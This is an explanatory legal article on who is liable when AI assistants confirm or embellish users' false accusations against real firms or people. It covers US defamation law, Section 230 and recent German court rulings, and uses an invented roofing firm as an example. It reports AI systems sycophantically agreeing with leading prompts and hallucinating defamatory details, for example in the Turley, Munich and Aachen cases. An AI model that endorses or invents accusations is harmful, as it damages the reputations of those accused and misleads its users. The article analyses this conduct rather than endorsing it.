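# Liability when an AI assistant endorses a user's false accusations about a real organization or person

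## Defamation law and how an assistant comes to agree with an accusation

Defamation is the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation by communicating a false statement of fact about them to another person. Courts developed the law around human speakers and businesses, such as newspapers and bookshops, that spread what people wrote. AI assistants don't fit well into either group. They are products that use a language model to answer in text or speech, including ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results. A user may ask an assistant whether a named company cheats its customers, or say that it does, and the assistant may confirm the accusation or add to it.

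If the accusation is false, the company might sue the provider, which builds the assistant or offers it to the public; the deployer, a business that puts another company's model into its own product; or the user who raised the accusation. Courts have begun to rule against providers. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge, Adams (2026), refused to dismiss a suit at the stage where a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true.

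### What the accused party has to show

American defamation law is mostly state law, and its elements vary slightly by state. Many courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1977 summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Defamation*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), reproduces the Restatement's test. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them, published it to a third party without a legal privilege (such as the one for court testimony), and was at least negligent. The plaintiff must also prove harm, unless the statement is of a kind that does not require such proof.

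Suppose someone claims that Halden Roofing, an invented firm that finishes every job for which it takes a deposit, takes deposits and vanishes. That is a statement of fact, because anyone with access to the firm's contracts could check it. "Halden is the worst roofer in town" is opinion, and opinion is not defamatory. Lyrissa Lidsky, a law professor who is helping to draft the ALI's next Restatement, explains in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight* that the statement must be verifiable and materially false, and must damage the reputation of an identifiable plaintiff. The statement need not name the plaintiff. The Digital Media Law Project notes that it is enough if people who know the plaintiff would recognise who is meant, so "the roofers with the green vans on Mill Street" could be sufficient.

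Publication in defamation law requires an audience of only one person other than the plaintiff. If a caller tells Halden's owner that she is a thief, she may be upset, but nobody else thinks less of her. Robert Post, Lidsky's fellow drafter, adds in the same interview that a person cannot publish a defamation without knowing the content of what they pass on. That requirement is hard to apply to assistants, since ordinarily no employee of the provider reads a reply before the user does.

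The fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove actual malice. This means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant bore ill will. A private plaintiff must show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, when the statement concerns a matter of public interest. A language model has no state of mind that a court could examine in this way. Two practising lawyers, T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson, suggest in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) that courts may instead ask whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the model, or in leaving a false statement uncorrected after a complaint.

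Courts traditionally presumed harm from written defamation (libel) but, outside a few categories, required proof of loss for spoken defamation (slander). That distinction would be hard to defend for an assistant that reads its answers aloud. The ALI's draft, excerpted in The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*, merges the two into a single wrong with one set of elements. Members approved the draft in 2026, subject to amendments, according to ALI's *Torts* page. The draft is persuasive but not binding, so states may keep the distinction.

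English law differs from this mainly on harm and proof. Under the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013*, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm, which for a trading company means serious financial loss. The defendant must prove that the statement is substantially true. German law protects reputation through general rights of personality and business reputation. An accused party can get an order stopping a false factual claim without proving fault, but damages require fault.

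### How a language model produces a reply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of an assistant into stages. In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, usually by having it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Post-training then adjusts the model towards replies that people want, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer and penalises the others. Finally, the company builds the model into a product with a chat window, filters and perhaps web search.

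To produce a reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, including the user's message. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out this procedure mathematically, and *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes the reply as a token-by-token continuation of the query.

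Because of the random draw, two people who type the same question about Halden Roofing can get different answers, and the firm may be unable to reproduce the answer that lost it a customer. The model calculates every word of the reply from input that includes the user's accusation. This procedure does not itself check the reply against the facts about Halden. Web search can help if it finds the right pages and the model follows them.

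### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates without support in any source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation is statistical. Suppose one used the model as a judge that sorts plausible statements into valid and erroneous. Kalai and colleagues, three of the four of them at OpenAI, proved that the rate at which a pre-trained model generates errors is at least

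2 × (its error rate as a judge) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of erroneous ones) − δ,

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pre-training. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not met them in training can only guess, and its error rate as a judge is high. If wrong answers also far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays (364 wrong dates for each right one), the subtracted terms are small and the model must often generate falsehoods. One consequence concerns rare facts: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

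A small roofing firm probably leaves few traces in training data. The number of customers it supposedly cheated, the year, and the agency that supposedly investigated each have many plausible wrong values, so the bound is strongest for invented details like these. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues treat such questions separately.

Post-training reduces hallucination but doesn't remove it, and they argue that this is partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

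*Libel by Chatbot* (Browning, 2026) describes an elaborate guess by ChatGPT, which falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexually harassing students in reply to a colleague who was researching harassment cases. The reply cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article, described a trip to Alaska that never took place, and placed Turley at a university where he had never taught. In Browning's account, the colleague was looking for cases in general, so the model produced the accusation itself rather than agreeing with one.

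### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. Agreement is often right. If Halden did keep deposits, "yes" would be a correct answer and would not defame anyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. It sorts replies into seven types, from strong challenge, through neutral replies and omissions, to implicit and then explicit validation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also counts replies that proceed as if the user's premise were true, or leave it uncorrected, provided that this makes the reply materially less sound.

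A model can give a sycophantic answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, picked exam questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user added something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied internal activity from the plain run into the run with the opinion, layer by layer, to find where the correct answer came back. In a small Llama model, the user's opinion began to have an effect at around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. Switching off a few of the components that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. So the opinion biases how the model retrieves the answer. The study covered three small open models on exam and trivia questions.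 Because it kept only the questions where the answer flipped, it doesn't measure how often flipping happens.

The model may have no correct answer about Halden Roofing to abandon, which seems to increase the risk that it will agree with a false accusation. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question 50 or 100 times and measured its uncertainty by how much its answers varied. They then suggested a different, wrong answer and recorded whether the model switched. On economics questions, the seven models switched on average about 10 per cent of the time when their earlier answers had all agreed, and about 38 per cent when they had varied. These were also exam questions and involved no accusations, but the result suggests that a model that has learned little about a firm is more likely both to invent facts about it and to accept the user's false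 claims.

The source of this tendency is less settled. The usual explanation is that human raters like agreement and post-training passes that preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three sets of human ratings and found only a weak preference for validating replies, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Results differed between the datasets for invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, probably the category closest to an accusation of cheating. In one dataset, raters preferred the more validating of two replies more often than the less validating one, by a margin of 23 percentage points; in another, the margin was slightly negative. The researchers also found that giving 14 models a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Part of the problem is therefore a product decision, because a company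 chooses whether its assistant remembers its users.

### Who might answer for the reply

The provider and deployer can be the same company, as when Google runs its own model in its search engine, but they are often separate. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a customer service chatbot that one company designs using another company's model. If a home-repair website offered such a chatbot and it called Halden a fraud, the provider would have trained the model, and the website would have chosen to offer it to homeowners, perhaps with its own instructions.

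Users are most clearly involved when they repeat what an assistant told them. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) imagines a reporter who asks an assistant about a college football player and prints its answer unchecked. The answer includes an arrest that belongs to a different player with the same name, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. A user who supplies the accusation has contributed more than this reporter, who started with an open question. That user may also have already defamed the accused firm by telling other people.

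### Four prompts and four replies

The Halden Roofing example, invented throughout, can be varied on both sides of the conversation. The user might write any of these:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Is Halden Roofing reliable?" |
| Leading question | "I'm looking at Halden Roofing. They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" |
| Flat accusation | "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes. Tell me I'm right." |
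| Instruction | "Write a damning review of Halden Roofing, about how it takes deposits and vanishes." |

Every prompt except the neutral question is a leading prompt, meaning that it takes the accusation for granted or invites agreement with it. Each of the replies below could answer the leading question.

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Attributes | "You say that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes. If you have paid one, keep the receipt." |
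| Endorses | "Yes, they do." |
| Elaborates | "Yes. Eleven homeowners lost their deposits last year, and the attorney general is investigating." |
| Corrects | "I found nothing to support that. Halden Roofing has finished the jobs it took deposits for." |

The correcting reply is true and harms nobody. The elaborating reply probably combines both routes. Its "yes" goes along with the user, while the eleven homeowners and the investigation are hallucinations. "Yes, they do" is defamatory only when read with the question, because the model merely agreed to an accusation the user wrote. The attributing reply accurately reports what the user said, but it does not dispute the accusation and gives advice suited to a customer of a dishonest firm. It could count as sycophancy under the broader definition because it fails to correct the user.

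The prompts also matter. If the assistant answers the neutral question with a story about vanished deposits, the user did not supply that story. The instruction asks instead for a review in the voice of a cheated customer, presumably meant for other people to read. That review would contain both opinion ("avoid this company") and a false statement of fact about what Halden did with the money.

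## When the accusation becomes the assistant's own statement

American law treats someone who repeats a libel much like its author, so a provider sued over "Yes, they do" has a weak defence if it argues that the assistant only agreed with the user's accusation. A Munich court reached a similar result through different reasoning in May 2026, when it treated an AI answer that began with "yes" as Google's own statement.

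### The republication rule

Section 578 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes anyone who repeats a defamatory statement liable as if they had published it originally. Suppose a neighbour tells Anna that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes, and Anna tells Ben. Anna has also published the accusation. Under the Restatement's comments, naming the neighbour or saying she doesn't believe the story does not protect her, because Ben may still hire another roofer. Without this rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a rumour by attributing it to others.

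The rule has limits. People who just deliver or transmit someone else's words, such as booksellers, are liable only if they know or have reason to know the words are defamatory. Most states also protect fair and accurate reports of court cases and other official proceedings, so a newspaper could report that a prosecutor had charged Halden's owner with theft. The accused party must also prove that the repeater was at fault, and Anna may not have been negligent if her neighbour is usually reliable.

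A provider would struggle to present its assistant as a bookseller, because the assistant composes each reply itself. How much the accused party needs the republication rule depends on the reply. If the assistant reports the accusation ("Two reviewers write that Halden kept their deposits"), Halden needs the rule, because it may be literally true that two reviewers wrote that. If the assistant endorses the accusation, it asserts it directly. If it elaborates, nobody else has stated the added details, so the provider can't claim to have passed them on. A damning review drafted at the user's request is harder to classify, because the user knows that the assistant is writing in a customer's voice and isn't vouching for the events.

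In the United States, a provider may also argue that Section 230 protects it because the user supplied the accusation. Whether Section 230 applies is a separate question from whether the reply repeats or asserts the accusation.

### Fact and opinion

A provider might also argue that the assistant only gave an opinion. In the leading American case on this, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), an Ohio high school wrestling coach testified at a hearing about a brawl at a match, and a local newspaper columnist wrote that he had lied under oath. The newspaper argued that the column was opinion.

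The Supreme Court refused to create a separate constitutional exemption for anything labeled opinion. A court could check whether the coach had lied by comparing his testimony with other evidence. Someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that they know supporting facts, and can do as much damage as someone who calls Jones a liar outright. Even a speaker who sets out the supporting facts may be liable if those facts are wrong or incomplete. The Constitution still protects statements that nobody could prove false, and exaggeration that no reasonable reader would take literally.

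Hedging would probably not help a provider whose assistant wrote "Halden seems to be a scam" instead of "Halden is a scam". Both sentences imply that something happened to customers' money. The implication may even be stronger than in a newspaper column, because a user who has just watched an assistant search the web will probably assume that it found evidence.

German courts also ask whether evidence could prove a statement true or false. If the statement is an opinion, the court still weighs the speaker's freedom of expression against the accused party's reputation, and it gives less weight to an opinion that rests on false facts. The Munich court, for example, classified the central accusation as an opinion and banned it anyway.

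### The Munich case

On 28 May 2026, a regional court ruled on a claim against Google by a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries (LG München I, 2026, file number 26 O 869/26). When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into the search box, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026, a search for these terms produced an AI Overview, a text that Google's generative AI writes and places with the search results. It began with "Ja" ("yes") and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. A search on 26 January produced a different overview, which also began with "Ja" and stated that there were signs of scams. Both overviews then listed the features of the supposed scam and ended with advice. The law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) translates some of the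 advice, which told readers to be "extremely cautious", cancel any subscription in good time and not pay unjustified demands.

The publishers argued that the AI had mixed them up with other companies. The overviews cited a law firm's article, but it warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a quick order that stops a statement before any full trial. To get it, they only had to make their case credible, and they did so partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies. The court granted most of what they asked for and threatened Google with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

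### Why the answer was Google's own statement

Under German law, a person who directly interferes with someone's rights is responsible as a direct *Störer* (roughly, "interferer"). Someone who contributes to another person's interference is an indirect *Störer* and has narrower duties. Google argued that it could at most be an indirect *Störer* because its search engine automatically displayed information from other people's websites.

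LG München I applied a test from the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Under that test, a search engine operator makes third-party content its own if a reasonable average user would see it as having visibly taken responsibility for that content. Courts are supposed to be cautious about finding that an operator has done so. LG München I found that the overviews went well beyond displaying other people's content.

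The overview opened with "Ja" ("yes"), which affirmed the query, and the court considered that this alone went beyond presenting links. The court also considered the overview's structure. The AI had summarised the results in its own words and arranged them into an introduction, a list of scam features and recommendations, which none of the linked pages did.

The court put most weight on the claims that the publishers were connected with the other business and frequently changed names. None of the linked pages made these claims, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. It added that Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI and only it had influence over the algorithms.

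In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for the search terms its autocomplete suggested, but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court considered the overview a different matter because the publishers were complaining about a newly written text, not the search term "scam". In the court's words, the text formulated "eine eigene Antwort (nicht Frage)" (an answer of its own, not a question).

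This part of the judgment matters most for leading prompts, because the query already contained the accusation and Google was still held responsible for answering "yes". But Google did not dispute that the accusing word came from its own autocomplete, and a name followed by "scam" may just as easily be a worried customer's question. A user who writes "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes. Tell me I'm right" contributes considerably more. The court did not have to decide whether that would make a difference, but its reasons concern the content of the answer and would mostly apply to that user's prompt too.

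### Why links did not help

Google argued that reasonable users could see from the links that the overview was based on other people's websites. At the hearing, its lawyers added that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the linked pages.

The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this to newspapers. Many people read only the front page, so a headline that makes sense by itself can violate someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it. The court reasoned that an AI Overview is similarly complete in itself. These overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users ordinarily had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to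 read all the linked pages.

Under this reasoning, a court might read an overview differently if it clearly stated that the accusation had not been verified. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably make less difference, because the specific answer would still begin with "yes".

### Hosting and search privileges

Under the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act, a company that stores material for its users isn't liable for illegal material as long as it doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. German case law gave search engines similar protection. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine operator has to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that an operator can't vet every page it finds and usually has no contact with the authors, and that people could hardly use the internet without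 search engines.

LG München I held that neither the hosting privilege nor the protection for search engines covered Google's AI Overviews. The hosting privilege covers other people's material, and the overviews were Google's own. The reasons for protecting search engines didn't apply because Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors, and people can find what they need on the internet without AI Overviews. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but offered no evidence.

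The court was also concerned that the publishers had no one else to sue. The linked websites had never made the false claims, so an order against them would have been useless. If Google only had to react to obvious violations, an accused party would have no remedy against a false claim that takes some research to disprove. This is probably the court's strongest argument, and it applies to any hallucinated accusation, because no one else made the claim.

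Two points limit what the case decides about the Digital Services Act. The Act allows national courts to order a company to end a violation even when the privilege applies, so the privilege might not have prevented this injunction. The court also thought it conceivable that a provider has to check an overview only after someone has complained. It did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form.

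### Which accusations the court banned

The court went through the accusations one by one. The table summarises its findings.

| Accusation against the publishers | Court's assessment | Injunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion resting on a false fact | Yes |
| Connected with certain other companies | False statement of fact | Yes |
| Lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion with no factual basis | Yes |
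| Bill customers on the basis of phone calls that never took place (parent company only) | False statement of fact, apparently from the article about another business | Yes |
| Demand payment from customers who have paid, often change names and web addresses, withhold paid digital content, ignore enquiries | Statements of fact that Google could not support | Yes |
| Work with a particular debt collector | Statement of fact, but the publishers offered no evidence against it | No |
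| Sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | In neither overview | No |

The German court found a factual core in the accusation that the company was "known for" scams, since a company can be known for something only if a fairly large group of people has heard of it. But whether practices are dubious is a judgement, so the court treated the whole statement as opinion. It still banned the statement because the accusation rested mainly on a false claim that the company was connected with the other companies.

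The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual when balancing the two sides' interests, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person at Google held it. The court therefore saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business. A columnist who sincerely but wrongly distrusts a company would be in a better position. A provider whose assistant sycophantically agrees with users would find it hard to claim the columnist's protection, since nobody at the company holds the belief.

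Google also pointed to negative customer reviews. The court replied that anonymous reviews did not prove the accusations, and that they mostly concerned poor service and badly handled orders. They didn't describe customers who had unknowingly taken out subscriptions. Google could not claim that it had merely passed on the reviews either, because the AI had turned them into statements that no reviewer had made in those words.

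The two refusals matter for replies that only hint at an accusation. Google didn't have to prove the claim about working with a debt collector, because that claim alone isn't damaging enough. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, and their sworn statement didn't mention it. The last accusation in the table was, at most, a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. German courts ban a claim made "between the lines" only if it is a claim of fact and readers can hardly avoid inferring it.

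Google also argued that the request was too vague because it did not specify the search terms, but the court found the reproduced overviews precise enough. Google further argued that there was no risk of repetition because the disputed texts no longer appeared. By then, searches were producing other overviews, one of which distinguished the publisher from the dubious business. The court rejected this argument because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

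### The appeal and the contrary view from Berlin

Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal. The company told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not about how AI Overviews work in general (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December 2026. The judgment is a first-instance decision in interim proceedings, so a higher court could still take a different view.

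A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI Overview and AI Mode (which answers questions in a chat-like format) recommended cheap imitations when users asked for them. The company argued, among other things, that Google was using the company's trademarks in its own content.

The Berlin court rejected the claim. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees the AI texts as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write content of its own, even where the AI does not expressly cite a source. It also held that Google did not control what the answers said, because that depended only on which third-party information matched the query.

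SKW Schwarz consider the two decisions compatible. The perfume answers largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich overviews added false connections and advice. The trademark test is also narrower, because it depends on whether Google used the marks in its own commercial communication. These differences explain the outcomes well, but the courts still disagree about how users see these texts. The Munich judges thought users would take the overview as a finished answer from Google, whereas the Berlin judges thought they would see a summary of other people's pages. A higher court will probably have to choose between these descriptions, or decide that the answer depends on the particular text.

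Another law firm's analysis, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always used automated processes to organise information, so it isn't obvious that writing the result in natural language should make the provider its author. It adds that providers might suppress too much legitimate information if they had to answer for every generated sentence. These are reasonable objections to a broad reading of the Munich judgment, under which any summary would be the provider's own statement. They are much less convincing when a claim appears in no source, because the provider is then not organising anyone else's information.

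### Hamburg and Aachen

The Munich court wasn't the first in Germany to hold an AI company responsible for its assistant's statement. On 23 September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim injunction against xAI, the company behind the assistant Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok answers users publicly on X through its own account. In August 2025, it replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. The reply cited a television news programme and parliamentary reports as its sources.

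Campact denied receiving any public money. The court considered Grok's claim damaging in its context, so xAI had to support it. xAI offered no support, so the court treated the claim as false. It made no difference that an AI had written the reply. Grok describes its statements as fact-based, so the court expected users to give them particular weight. In the court's view, xAI had made the statement its own simply by presenting it on the account.

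This reasoning takes fewer steps to establish liability than the Munich court's, since the Hamburg court did not compare the reply with its sources or examine its structure. But the order gives only a few sentences of reasoning, and xAI did not contest the facts. The order also omits the user's message. The reply reads like a response to a request for examples, so Grok may have brought up Campact itself. If so, the order would be of little help in judging a case where the user had already accused the group.

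In a case from Aachen, the user's search was closer to a leading question. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a senior doctor whose colleague alerted him to a Google search for his name and "Freistellung" (release from work duties). Google's AI Mode answered that the doctor had been released from his duties, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned a different former professor. The Aachen court issued an interim injunction and held Google responsible as a *Störer*. The search term hinted at most at the release from duties, and the AI added the conviction and the employment cases.

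### The four replies about Halden Roofing

The elaborating reply ("Yes. Eleven homeowners lost their deposits last year, and the attorney general is investigating") is the easiest case for Halden. Both details can be checked, so *Milkovich* gives the provider little help. Neither the user nor any website supplied them, and the Munich court gave the most weight to claims of this kind. Even the Berlin court's reasoning offers the provider limited support, because the court assumed that the AI was summarising information that third parties had published.

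A reply of "Yes, they do" is less certain to make the accusation the assistant's own statement. German courts interpret a statement in the context its readers can see, so they would probably read the question and reply together as an assertion of fact about the firm. An American court could reach the same result by treating the "yes" either as a direct assertion or as a repetition of the user's accusation. But the Munich overviews contained much more than a "yes", so the court never had to decide whether one word would have been enough. The provider would have its strongest case if the assistant said only "yes" and linked to accounts from customers who describe losing deposits. The Berlin court might see that as a search result, but the Munich court probably wouldn't, given how it dealt with the customer reviews.

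The attributing reply ("You say that Halden Roofing takes deposits and vanishes. If you have paid one, keep the receipt") produces different results in the two countries. Under the republication rule, accurate attribution is no defence, although repeating an accusation only to the person who made it probably cannot harm anyone. Under the German test, "you say" makes it hard to argue that the provider has visibly taken responsibility for the accusation. The advice about the receipt would also suit an honest roofer's customers, so readers need not conclude that Halden is a fraud.

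None of these rules make the correcting reply a problem. An assistant that is less sure of its facts has to be more careful, particularly when the user has accused nobody. If someone asks only whether Halden is reliable, and the assistant answers "Some people say they take deposits and vanish, but I can't confirm that", it has spread the rumour to another person. Under the Restatement, expressing doubt would not prevent liability.

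The damning review is different because the user knows it is a draft and is unlikely to read it as the provider's finding about Halden. Once the user posts it, other people may believe the accusation, but they will take it as the user's own experience. The provider, like a ghostwriter, could then say that it only put the user's account into words, unless the assistant had also invented the date, the amount of the deposit or the unanswered phone calls.

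## Section 230 when the user supplied the accusation

Since 1996, Section 230 has protected online services in the United States from claims over material that someone else provided. If a user types "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes" and the assistant repeats it, the provider can concede that its assistant repeated a libel and still ask a court to dismiss the case because the accusation came from the user. This defence probably fails for most replies that endorse the accusation or elaborate on it, but the reasons come from older cases about websites, which don't fit assistants exactly. No court appears to have ruled on the defence in a defamation suit over an assistant's reply.

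### What the law protects

Section 230(c)(1) applies to any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", which includes websites, internet access companies and the people who use them. A court may not treat them as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company can be both a service provider and a content provider. For example, a newspaper has this protection for readers' comments on its website, but not for its own articles.

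Congress passed Section 230 partly to overturn *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York decision. The court held that the operator of a message board could be liable for a user's defamatory post because the operator moderated the board. This gave operators a reason not to moderate at all.

Unlike a bookseller's defence, Section 230 also protects a company that knows about the libel. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the plaintiff complained that AOL had been slow to remove defamatory messages, had refused to post retractions and had failed to screen for similar messages. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim. If the same rule covered assistants, the provider could ignore Halden's repeated reports of a false answer. American courts also cannot enforce a foreign defamation judgment that is inconsistent with Section 230, so a German company that won damages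 over an AI summary might then be unable to collect them through an American court.

The Sixth Circuit's *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC* (2014) lists three conditions for the Section 230 defence. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, another information content provider must have provided the information, and the claim must treat the defendant as its publisher or speaker. A defamation suit over an assistant's output plainly treats the provider as a publisher or speaker. An online assistant is probably also an interactive computer service, since that term extends to software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". The main dispute is whether someone else provided the information.

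### The argument for immunity

A provider could put its case in three steps:

1. The user provided the accusation.
2. The assistant only processed what the user provided.
3. The provider is therefore not the author, and a court may not hold it liable as the publisher.

Courts would probably assess these claims with the "material contribution" test from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. Roommates.com matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. It required users to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to decide which listings to hide from them. Users could also write freely in a box for additional comments. Fair housing groups sued, alleging that the questions, the filtering and the comments were all illegal discrimination.

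The judges held that Section 230 did not protect the company from liability for the compulsory questions or the search system built on them, because the company had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. It did protect the company from liability for the comments, which users wrote and the site published unchanged. The Sixth Circuit later explained that a material contribution means responsibility for what makes the content unlawful, and that doing what is necessary to display the content isn't enough.

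In an example from the Ninth Circuit, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post or shortens it keeps Section 230 protection. The editor would lose it by deleting "not" from the message "[Name] did not steal the artwork", because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

A user who writes a leading prompt does provide the accusation, but Halden would be suing over the reply. The Sixth Circuit wrote that immunity depends on the "pedigree" of the particular content at issue, so a court would have to look at where each part of the reply came from. The user wrote that Halden takes deposits and vanishes, but the claims that eleven homeowners lost money and that the attorney general is investigating did not come from the user.

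The provider might reply that these details still came from other people, because the model learned from text that other people wrote. Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers in the case against Google, answered this "remix" argument in the Daily Journal in February 2026, saying it should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. Baughman also cited law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people, too, make all their speech by rearranging words they have encountered. People still count as authors of what they write, even though they learned the language from others.

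The provider has better support for Section 230 protection if the assistant only processed the user's accusation. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone uses it to look for a "white roommate", because it is a neutral tool. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google even though a search result had run together fragments from two neighbouring court cases, making a man falsely appear to be involved in a case of indecency with a child. All the words came from the source page, and Google's software had only shortened and displayed them.

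Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, make a similar argument about AI tools that write advertisements. They say the content depends on what the user enters, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. A sycophantic assistant could also be called neutral in this sense, because it would agree with users who praise Halden as readily as with users who accuse it.

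But if a user asks "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" and the assistant answers "Yes, they do", the reply turns a question into an assertion instead of shortening or displaying what the user wrote. That is fairly close to deleting "not", since the user had not yet stated as a fact that Halden cheats people. The comparison is weaker if the user wrote a flat accusation, because the assertion was already there, but the assistant still adds a confirmation that nobody else gave.

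Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content, so a user and an AI provider can both be information content providers for the same sentence. Even if the AI provider proves that the user contributed, it still has to show that it did not materially contribute itself.

An accused party might not need the material contribution test. The Ninth Circuit devised it to interpret the word "development", because Roommates.com had shaped content that users wrote. The definition also covers "creation", and the model composes every sentence of a reply. This textual argument is strong, although a court might still apply the test to decide who was responsible for the part that makes the reply unlawful.

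### *Jones v. Dirty World*

A provider's best authority would be *Jones*. TheDirty.com was a gossip website whose users anonymously uploaded stories about people, most of whom were not famous. Its founder, Nik Richie, and his staff chose about 150 to 200 submissions to publish each day out of thousands, and Richie usually added a one-line comment signed "-nik".

In late 2009, users posted about Sarah Jones, a Kentucky high school teacher and cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals football team. One wrote that she had slept with the team's players. Another wrote that she probably had two sexually transmitted infections and that her former boyfriend boasted of having sex with her in her classroom. Under the second post, Richie wrote: "Why are all high school teachers freaks in the sack?" Jones sent more than 27 emails asking for the posts to be removed, but Richie left them up. A jury awarded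 her $38,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

The trial judge had let the case proceed because Richie encouraged such posts and because his comments "effectively ratified and adopted" them. The Sixth Circuit rejected both theories and overturned the verdict. Many websites encourage users to submit complaints about fraud, overcharging or bed bugs, and many comment on what they receive or gather it into reports. The court reasoned that if encouragement were enough for liability, any business that disliked a complaint could threaten to sue the website until it gave in. The judges thought the adoption theory fit the material contribution test even less well, because a person who comments on a statement afterwards isn't responsible for what made it unlawful.

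Richie did not get the same protection for his own words. The court called him an information content provider as to his comment, and held that Section 230 protects such comments "so long as those comments are not themselves actionable". Jones had sued only over the users' posts and never alleged that Richie's comments defamed her.

A provider would argue that the assistant's "yes" only adopts the user's accusation. The word has no content without the accusation, so holding the provider liable for it would amount to holding it liable for the accusation. The assistant also replied only after the user had written the accusation, just as Richie commented after the posts were up. The Ninth Circuit, in a passage the Sixth Circuit quoted, told courts to resolve close cases in favour of immunity so that websites don't have to fight off claims that they "tacitly assented" to what users wrote.

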